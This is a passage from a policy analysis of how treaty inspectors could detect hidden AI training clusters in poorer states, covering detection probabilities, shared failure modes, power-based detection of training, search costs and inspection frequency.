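Suppose there is a 10% chance that one cause defeats all three methods, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. The combined miss rate rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 0.105. The remaining probability is then about 0.1%, nearly 18 times as high as if the methods always failed independently.

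Small doubts about individual states can add up to real doubt when inspectors check many of them. If inspectors got the same empty result in 100 such states, the chance that at least one was hiding a cluster would be 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the remaining probability for one state. This chance is 0.6% if the failures are independent and 10% with the shared cause.

Confidence also depends on the prior. A 1% prior in each of 100 states is probably too high, because it implies a 63% chance that at least one of them has a 200 MW cluster. Eritrea's power system is so limited that its prior is close to zero. After a credible tip, inspectors might start at 10%, and the same empty search, with the same shared cause, would then leave a probability of 1.2%.

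### Smaller clusters

The next table repeats the calculation for a 4 MW cluster and for a dispersed network of small sites drawing 12 MW in total. Either could complete 10^25 FLOP in about 100 days. The miss rates are again invented, but their pattern follows the evidence. For example, images cannot pick out rooms of sixteen chips, and the ledger is slightly less likely to miss the dispersed network because that network needs three times as many chips.

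| | 200 MW cluster | 4 MW cluster | Dispersed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger misses it | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Images miss it | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Grid data miss it | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| All three miss it, if independent | 0.6% | 38% | 48% |
| Remaining probability in one state | 0.006% | 0.39% | 0.48% |
| The same, with a 10% shared cause | 0.11% | 0.45% | 0.53% |
| At least one in 100 states, if independent | 0.6% | 32% | 38% |
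| The same, with a 10% shared cause | 10% | 36% | 41% |

For the dispersed network, three searches that find nothing only halve the original 1% probability. The shared cause of failure makes little difference in either of the smaller cases, because the methods miss so often anyway.

The best way to improve the search therefore depends on the size of cluster inspectors are worried about. Against the 4 MW cluster, cutting the ledger's miss rate from 60% to 10% would reduce the combined miss rate from 38% to 6%, if the methods fail independently. Against the 200 MW cluster with the shared cause, the remaining probability would stay at about 0.1% even with a fourth method that caught half of all clusters, if the same cause defeated that method too. Inspectors would gain more by making the shared cause less likely.

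### What could defeat several methods at once

A government that supplies false records could weaken all three methods at once. It controls the customs entries in the ledger, the utility's accounts and perhaps the register of buildings that analysts use to choose sites. The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite images as a layer of verification independent of permits and company publications. That independence holds only if inspectors choose the buildings without relying on the government's register. Foreign exporters' records and neighbouring countries' electricity meters also help because the government does not control them.

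A foreign sponsor could keep a cluster out of both the ledger and the grid data without falsifying anything if it brought chips from its own factories and ran them on its own turbines and fuel. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and images still miss the cluster only 10% of the time. The combined miss rate for the 200 MW cluster would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006, or 1.5%. This is about a seventh of the 10.5% rate when one cause defeats all three methods, because the sponsor cannot influence the images.

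A site finished before monitoring began could escape all three methods, because inspectors look for changes from a baseline that would already include its chips, building and electricity use. This may be the most likely reason for all three to fail together, because a government needs only to build early.

A cheating state would make all of these choices on purpose. The 10% in the example has to apply to states that are hiding something, and it may be far too low for them. If it were 50% instead, the remaining probability of a 200 MW cluster would be 0.5% in one state, and the chance of at least one such cluster across 100 states would be about 40%.

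One sponsor might also use the same trick in many countries. If there were a 10% chance that all three methods failed in all 100 states at once, the chance of at least one hidden 200 MW cluster after 100 empty searches would be 15%, compared with 10% if the three methods failed together but independently in each state. If each state has a 1% prior chance of hosting a cluster, working methods should find about one in 100 states, so finding none makes it somewhat more likely that the methods have failed.

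Satellite images and power monitoring rely on different physical signals, but a small cluster, or one inside a smelter, is hard to detect with either. Proposals for AI verification often treat their methods as independent despite such overlaps. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, call these two independent channels because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

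Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification and think that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone. Three of them rely on features of the chips or on devices attached to them, so they can reveal little about chips that nobody has located. The other three are informants, interviews and national intelligence. A small, loyal staff could defeat informants and interviews at once.

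### Where miss rates could come from

Inspectors could measure some miss rates in blind trials. Organizers would choose a region where they already knew every data center, withhold the addresses and count how many the analysts found. The analysts would have to find 29 out of 29 sites to show with 95% confidence that a method misses no more than 10%, and 299 out of 299 to show that it misses no more than 1%.

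Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is enough for such a trial. Few would be in low-capability states, and analysts who do well in Virginia might do worse in Laos. A trial also has to cover whole territories, because a detector's accuracy on selected images does not show how many flagged images people would have to review. Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained a model to find Chinese missile sites that reached 98.2% average accuracy in tests. When they ran it on about 19.6 million image tiles from southeastern China, it flagged about 9,300 that needed further sorting.

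Testing the ledger, images and grid data on the same sites would also show how often they miss the same ones. Measuring that rate would take a large trial, since three independent methods with the miss rates in the first example would all miss only about one site in 170. But even a small trial could reveal an obvious shared weakness, such as every method missing data centers inside factories.

Inspectors would also need red teams, groups paid to behave like cheats, because owners of ordinary data centers are not trying to deceive anyone. With the host government's cooperation, a red team could rent a cold store, buy a few dozen servers through shell companies and try to disguise their electricity use. The inspectors would know only that the country might contain a test site. Baker and colleagues recommend red teaming for verification proposals, but nobody appears to have published an exercise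 that hid a real cluster in a country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes sting operations to catch chip owners willing to sell to secret projects. Inspectors could roughly estimate the ledger's miss rate by counting how many sellers reported the approach.

Inspectors cannot stage some causes of failure, such as a government falsifying records across several ministries. For these, they could ask experts to estimate probabilities separately before discussing them, and give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Existing expert work is less specific. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate how feasible various mechanisms are and how long they would take to develop, but not how often they would find a cluster.

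*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts at most a few real attempts to deceive the strongest nuclear verification systems, which detected them all. If there were three attempts, detecting all three would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a secret programme's cumulative chance of escaping discovery. It takes a detection rate of about 90% from IAEA standards and assumes a 50% chance of detection when technologies for hiding and for finding a programme are evenly matched, but neither number is a measured success rate.

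Inspectors would probably be overconfident if they used the detection rate from nuclear inspections to estimate their own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

The same record lends some support to a rough prior near 1%. The four secret nuclear sites described earlier were in three countries, or 1.6% of the about 190 where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024. Those cases are spread over several decades, and a fuller list of violators would raise the percentage. Governments may also want a secret AI cluster more or less than they wanted a bomb.

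### What researchers have estimated so far

No published study appears to give the probability of detecting a hidden AI cluster in a low-capability state. The nearest estimate is Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement, given without a probability, that inspectors could find most clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding them. The figure relies on Clymer's image classifier, which missed all four sites below 10 MW in its sample. With so few sites, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 53% at 95% confidence, so the result does not show that small sites are undetectable. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

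MIRI concludes that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep dispersed training secret, but again gives no probability. It assumes that the parties locate a very large share of existing chips when the agreement begins, and that technicians need to visit tens of thousands of small sites. A training run of 10^25 FLOP might need only hundreds of sites, so MIRI's conclusion applies better to larger networks. Teague and colleagues also expect several methods to compensate for one another's weaknesses in a search for underwater sites, but they do not estimate how likely the combined search is to succeed.

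Smuggling provides the best real evidence of how much a ledger might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these, so public evidence leaves out about 55% of the smuggled computing power at the central estimate and about 80% at the top of the range.

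These figures make the invented 60% miss rate for the 4 MW cluster look reasonable and the 30% for the 200 MW cluster perhaps too low. However, treaty inspectors would have manufacturers' records that journalists lack, and a purchase of 146,000 H100s, more than a fifth of all the smuggling in the central estimate, would be harder to overlook than an average scheme. If the ledger missed the 200 MW cluster 55% of the time instead of 30%, the remaining probability would rise from 0.006% to 0.011%, assuming independent failures.

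Locating a high share of chips, such as the 98.5% in *Introducing Plan A*, also doesn't guarantee a high chance of finding a cluster. The other 1.5% would be scattered across the world if they were lost by accident, but a sponsor who had collected them on purpose would have a cluster made entirely of chips missing from the ledger.

### False alarms and their diplomatic price

So far the example has assumed that innocent states never trigger an alarm. If each method instead wrongly flagged 10% of innocent states, again independently, about 27 of every 100 innocent states would trigger at least one alarm. With a 1% prior and the miss rates for the 200 MW cluster, a state that triggered an alarm would have only a 3.6% chance of hiding a cluster.

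Inspectors could wait to act until two methods agreed. False alarms would fall to about 3 in every 100 innocent states, but the miss rate would rise from 0.6% to almost 10%. That trade makes sense before a public accusation, which can damage relations with a government whose cooperation the inspectors still need. It makes less sense before a private question or a routine visit, when a mistake does little harm.

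Visits can also introduce a new kind of error. If inspectors wrongly accepted an innocent explanation for one in ten of the clusters they had detected, the combined miss rate would be 0.006 + 0.994 × 0.1, or 10.5%, the same as with the 10% shared cause. Analysts can see a site and misjudge it, as they did with the reactor at al-Kibar.

Doubt can hurt a government politically even when inspectors find nothing. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that states will limit what verification exposes, leaving uncertainty that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. More intrusive checks may then expose more secrets and meet more resistance. Opponents could quote a published 0.1% probability that a hidden cluster remains, but an inspectorate that claimed certainty would lose its credibility the first time someone else found one.

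### Detection time against training time

A miss rate means little without a deadline, because the chance of finding a cluster grows with time. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, the chance of finding a cluster within t days is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time to discovery. Discovery took about five years on average in the four nuclear cases described earlier, but that average excludes any site that is still undiscovered.

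| Average time to discovery | 100-day run in an existing building | One year of construction, then a 100-day run | 740-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 22% | 33% |
| 1 year | 24% | 72% | 87% |
| 6 months | 42% | 92% | 98% |
| 43 days | 90% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Inspectors who worked at the pace of the nuclear cases would catch about one 100-day run in twenty before it finished. To catch nine in ten, they would need to find clusters in an average of 43 days. They have a far better chance of finding a new 40 MW site than servers in an existing office, because construction gives them much more time.

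The ledger is the slowest of the three methods, because trade figures and smuggling cases surface late. If its findings arrived only after the run had ended, inspectors would have to rely on images and grid data alone. On the invented figures, and assuming independent failures, the combined miss rate would rise from 0.6% to 2% for the 200 MW cluster, from 38% to 64% for the 4 MW cluster, and from 48% to 95% for the dispersed network. The ledger could still prevent a run by stopping the chips from arriving, but only if sellers reported large orders immediately.

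Inspectors can work much faster once they have a meter on a suspect building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests detectors on five-minute stretches of power readings. Each detector is set to flag 1% of the stretches from a site that is not training. A day has 288 stretches, so such a site would produce about three flags a day, while a disguised training run that triggered the detector 5% of the time would produce about 14. Inspectors could treat ten or more flags in a day as suspicious. If the stretches were independent, a site that is not training would reach that threshold on roughly one day in a thousand, and the disguised run would reach it on about nine days in ten.

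The study's counting rule works in a similar way and gave two false alarms in 2,000 day-long runs without training. Even the training runs that were hardest to detect triggered flags several times as often as runs without training, so longer observation would eventually expose them. Most attempts at disguise failed, and those that worked made the training slower or less effective. These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's doubts about classifying chip activity from power readings. The rule could help inspectors check the six data centers and four crypto mines on the fictional Norvia's list, unless the owners paused training while the meter was there, but it could not help them find a building that was not on the list.

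### What inspectors could say about each size

The confidence ratings below are judgements based on the evidence on each method, and no trial has tested them. They assume that inspectors have chip makers' sales records, recent images, monthly electricity accounts and the right to visit, and that every search has found nothing. Chip numbers are for H100s, and each single cluster could complete its training run in 100 days.

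| Cluster | Evidence that works | Confidence in absence | What an inspector could responsibly say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW, 146,000 chips (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | Limits of the power system, images, orders for large equipment, ledger | High | "A cluster of this size is very unlikely. The main doubt is a site finished before monitoring began." |
| 40 MW, 29,000 chips (10^26 FLOP) | Images of construction, equipment orders, ledger, electricity accounts where losses are low | Fairly high if nobody is hiding it, moderate otherwise | "We would probably have found a new site. We cannot exclude one inside a smelter, a mine or a large factory." |
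| 4 MW, 2,900 chips (10^25 FLOP) | Ledger, visits to listed buildings, informants | Low to moderate | "We found no cluster and explained every building on our list, but this search could easily miss one." |
| Dispersed, at least 8,700 chips (10^25 FLOP) | Ledger, informants, tracing of payments | Low, or moderate where chip records are good | "The recorded chips that we cannot locate are too few. We cannot exclude chips that nobody recorded." |
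| 0.4 MW, 290 chips (10^24 FLOP) | Ledger, informants | Low | "We have no evidence of a cluster, and our search adds little to the state's own declaration." |
| Just over 16 chips | Ledger, if the opening stock is reliable | Very low | "We can confirm the chips we counted. We have no basis for a conclusion about others." |

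## What the search costs and how often it must be repeated

Inspectors could be more confident about the smaller clusters if they searched more thoroughly and more often, but this would cost more. Because no AI inspectorate exists to provide actual costs, the estimates below combine published prices for satellite images with the budgets of nuclear inspectors. The remaining figures are assumptions.

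### One small state and one large one

Norvia is a fictional small state with an area of 50,000 km² and 5 million people. The first steps of the satellite search left 20 buildings there that could hold a 50 MW cluster and 900 that could hold a 5 MW one. Analysts then need detailed images, which companies sell by the square kilometre with a minimum order.

SkyFi, an online marketplace, is at the cheap end. Its *Pricing* (2025) lists existing images with 31–50 cm detail at $8 per km², with a minimum order of 5 km², and new ones at $12 per km², with a minimum of 25 km². LandInfo (2026), a reseller, charges up to $32.50 per km² for new images with 30 cm detail, plus 80% for places in high demand.

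Ordered separately at 25 km² each, images of all 900 buildings would cover nearly half of Norvia. Such buildings tend to stand together in industrial districts, so this estimate assumes that 100 orders would cover them:

50 MW search: 20 sites × 5 km² × $8 = $800

5 MW search: 100 districts × 25 km² × $32.50 = $81,250

New images of the whole country at the higher price would cost $1.6 million, so the free first step saves a lot of money.

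Nuclear inspections provide a basis for estimating the cost of a visit. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, including €68.6 million for the three divisions that carry out inspections. The agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Dividing the 2026 budget figures by the 2023 field days gives about €4,900 ($5,600) a day for the inspection divisions alone and €12,200 ($14,000) with laboratories, equipment and headquarters included, assuming $1.15 to the euro.

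Sending two inspectors for five days, long enough to visit about five sites, would therefore cost $56,000 to $140,000. In Norvia, the 50 MW search leaves three sites to visit, and the 5 MW search leaves ten.

The large poor state in the next table has an area of 1 million km² and 100 million people, which makes it about the size of Ethiopia. It has twenty times Norvia's population but only ten times as many candidate buildings, because it is poorer. The low case is the 50 MW search at low prices, and the high case is the 5 MW search at high prices. An analyst costs $200,000 a year, including software and overheads. The trade-data and grid-data figures are guesses, and the grid-data figure depends on the state sharing its accounts.

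| Yearly cost | Norvia, low | Norvia, high | Large state, low | Large state, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free images | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Purchased images | $800 | $81,000 | $8,000 | $813,000 |
| Analysts | $50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Trade-data subscription | $5,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Grid data and recorders | $5,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Visits | $56,000 (1 trip) | $280,000 (2 trips) | $336,000 (6 trips) | $2,800,000 (20 trips) |
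| Total | $117,000 | $636,000 | $574,000 | $4.9 million |

Analysts and site visits make up at least three-quarters of every cost total. A better way to rule out buildings without visiting them would therefore save much more than cheaper satellite images would.

### The bill for 100 states

If 80 of 100 states were like Norvia and 20 were like the larger one, a year's search would cost between $21 million and $149 million. An accelerator ledger covering all of them would add about $6 million for a staff of 30, bringing the total to $27–155 million. These figures exclude the cost of setting up the inspectorate and running the blind trials that would measure its miss rates.

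The nuclear test ban's organisation (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide monitoring network, reports a 2026 budget of $139.31 million and over 300 staff. The IAEA's verification budget is equivalent to $197 million. The AI search would cost less than IAEA verification in both cases, but slightly more than the CTBTO in the high case.

The IAEA team that analyses satellite images and other geographical data for the whole agency has a budget of €2.9 million ($3.4 million), which offers a rough check on the low case. In that case, purchased images and half of the analysts' time would cost about $4.2 million for 100 states. The same work would cost about $41 million in the high case, far more than governments have given nuclear inspectors for it.

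Open-source groups work on an even smaller scale. One analyst on a fellowship wrote the Federation of American Scientists' study of two data centers. The study describes recent detailed images as often too expensive to buy. Such groups can check individual sites, but a few researchers could not search 100 countries every year.

A single disputed country could strain the budget. The IAEA plans to spend €12.8 million (about $15 million) on Iran in 2026, more than half the low-case total for 100 states. Iran is an extreme comparison because it has large declared nuclear plants, but an inspectorate would still need a reserve for a long inquiry. It also could not count on receiving all its funding. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, complains in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* that €124.2 million in contributions to the IAEA is still unpaid, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025.

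The search costs much less than the largest clusters. The 200 MW cluster would cost about $7.7 billion, fifty times the high-case total, and Epoch AI forecasts that Microsoft's Fairwater site will cost more than $100 billion when complete. But in the high case, inspectors search for 5 MW sites, which cost about $150 million each, so they would spend roughly the price of one such site every year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do.

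### Which methods remove the most doubt per dollar

The invented miss rates from the earlier probability example allow a rough comparison of the methods. The comparison considers each method on its own and assumes the same 1% initial chance of a hidden cluster in Norvia. It assigns half of the analysts' time to images, a quarter to grid data and a quarter to trade data. The ledger's cost includes $60,000 for its share of the central staff's cost.

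| Cost of reducing the chance of a cluster by 0.1 percentage points | 200 MW cluster | 4 MW cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity accounts | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Satellite images | $3,000 | $91,000 |
| Accelerator ledger | $11,000 | $34,000 |

The 200 MW column uses the low-case costs, since a search that can find a 50 MW site would also cover a larger one. Images and electricity accounts give the best value against the largest cluster, and the ledger does against the small one. Electricity accounts look better here than they are because the calculation assumes that the state reports honestly. The ledger depends less on honest reporting.

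Inspectors should start by comparing a cluster's load with national electricity demand. This takes an analyst about a day, costs roughly $900, and can rule out the largest cluster in many small states. Inspectors should then check the supplier ledger and the free images, since neither needs the state's help. After that, they should get detailed images of the remaining buildings and examine the state's electricity accounts.

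Interviews with staff, a meter on a suspect building, extra visits and urgent images make sense only after an alarm. SkyFi charges $900, including the priority surcharge, for a new 25 km² image with 50 cm resolution. That is less than a fifth of the lower rate for one inspector-day, so analysts should order a new image before anyone books a flight. The yearly visits to randomly chosen data centers should continue with or without an alarm.

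Checking suppliers covers every state at once. Nvidia can report all its deliveries in one file, and makers of large transformers and chillers can do the same. One trade-data subscription, one image detector and one channel for informants could each cover all 100 countries. Only the analysts who study a country's buildings and the inspectors who visit them must repeat their work for each state.

### How often to look

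A yearly search sounds natural, but the right interval depends on how fast somebody could build a cluster and use it. The worst case is a project that begins the day after a search. The next search has to come early enough to leave time for a response:

longest interval to prevent the run = construction time − response time

longest interval to interrupt the run = construction time + training time − response time

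The response time covers analysis, new images, questions to the government and a visit. The next table assumes a response time of 60 days and a training time of 100 days.

| Project | Time to build | Interval to prevent the run | Interval to interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site, at the fastest pace Epoch AI reports | 365 days | 305 days | 405 days |
| Converted factory, at the pace of Colossus | 122 days | 62 days | 162 days |
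| Servers moved into an existing building | About 21 days | None is short enough | 61 days |

The 365-day figure is the time xAI projected for reaching a gigawatt at Colossus 2. Data centers usually take 18–30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but that includes planning, which satellites can't detect. Inspectors should base their schedule on the fastest builders, and a 50 MW site could be built faster than a gigawatt one.

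An annual search is therefore about two months too slow to prevent a run even at a site built from scratch. A search every five months would give inspectors two chances to notice the site. Software could check the free images for new construction much more often at little extra cost.

Conversions of existing data centers to AI rarely show in free images and need to be checked for more often. Meta's Prometheus site, an ordinary data center dating from 2017, switched to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt. Epoch AI expected the site's power to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. An inspector who had cleared the building in 2024 would have had to inspect it again within months.

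Inspectors would need new detailed images of the candidate sites about every two months to catch a conversion before training starts. In Norvia, six rounds for the 50 MW search would cost $36,000 a year at SkyFi's price. For the 5 MW search, five extra rounds at LandInfo's price would add about $406,000. Doing this in all 100 states would raise the total to between $37 million and $268 million, not counting any extra analysts' time. The upper figure is more than the IAEA spends on nuclear verification.

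An AI inspectorate could save money by searching some states less often than others. The IAEA similarly varies its inspection effort according to how quickly a state could acquire a nuclear weapon. When it revised its method for doing this, the expected number of yearly field activities fell or stayed the same for almost every state. An AI inspectorate could check states with surplus electricity and large empty factories every two months, and states that could not power a 40 MW cluster once or twice a year.

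That saving applies only to large clusters, because almost any state could power a small one. More frequent images would not help much with small clusters either. A 4 MW cluster that looks like a cold store in May will still look like one in July, so repeating the search would mostly repeat the same errors. For servers moved into an existing building, prompt reports from suppliers matter more than how often the search is repeated.

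### The burden on the inspected state

In a year with the more thorough search, Norvia's officials might spend about 108 working days on work for the inspectorate. This assumes two days a month on electricity accounts, two a month on import lists, two for each of the 15 buildings in question, and three officials to accompany each trip. Norvia could manage this, since it is half of one person's working year. It would be a greater burden for an island state whose statistics office has only a few staff.

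Producing the records would be harder. A government that publishes its electricity figures two years late cannot supply monthly accounts just because a treaty requires them. If inspectors treat every late record as suspicious, they will raise most of their false alarms in the states with the weakest administrations.

Wasil and colleagues expect intrusive inspections to raise privacy and sovereignty concerns. They think whether a government accepts inspections will depend partly on how much it distrusts other states and how seriously it takes the risks of AI. A low-capability state may reasonably object if foreign inspectors can enter its data centers while the countries that build frontier models negotiate exemptions for their own. An agreement would be easier to accept if the same access rules applied to every state.

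Inspections put commercial secrets at risk even if inspectors never read the data on a server. A competitor could work out how much metal a smelter makes from its meter readings, and could learn from customer lists and import invoices who buys from whom and at what price. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading these records on site and taking away only the result of the check, but they would then have less evidence to show other governments in a dispute.

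### Paying for better records

Poorer states could benefit from better records even if nobody hides a cluster. Norvia cannot explain 380 GWh of its yearly electricity supply, which would be worth $38 million at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Meters on its 80 or so feeders might cost $400,000 at $5,000 each. If they helped the utility charge for even a tenth of the missing electricity, they would recover their cost within weeks. Better customs records could also bring in unpaid duties.

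Nuclear inspectors already help states in this way, though with little money. The IAEA's COMPASS initiative helps governments build their nuclear accounting systems. The IAEA budget for 2026 includes about €1.0 million for training member states and lists another €3.6 million of such work that depends on voluntary contributions. The EU and several of its members help pay for COMPASS, according to the EEAS. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Belgium supports civilian nuclear development through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists €100,000 for similar work.

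One argument against paying is that a government protecting a cluster could take the money and still falsify the figures, so better records would help more against a private group or foreign sponsor operating without the government's knowledge. Another is that payments could give a state a reason to keep its records poor so that the aid continues. A third is the expense, since feeder meters for 100 states like Norvia would cost $40 million, enough to run the supplier ledger for more than six years.

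Donors who want to find clusters should pay for feeder meters before better national statistics, because the meters can reveal much smaller loads. If Norvia halved its unexplained electricity, total losses would fall from 23% to about 17%, but the smallest load that stood out in the national accounts would fall only from 18 MW to about 14 MW.

They could also insist that the meters send readings to the inspectorate and the utility at the same time, which would make them harder to falsify later. The IAEA already uses similar equipment, and its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors in the field were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. On those terms, paying for meters seems worthwhile in states with spare power and poor records, once the supplier ledger has its own funding.
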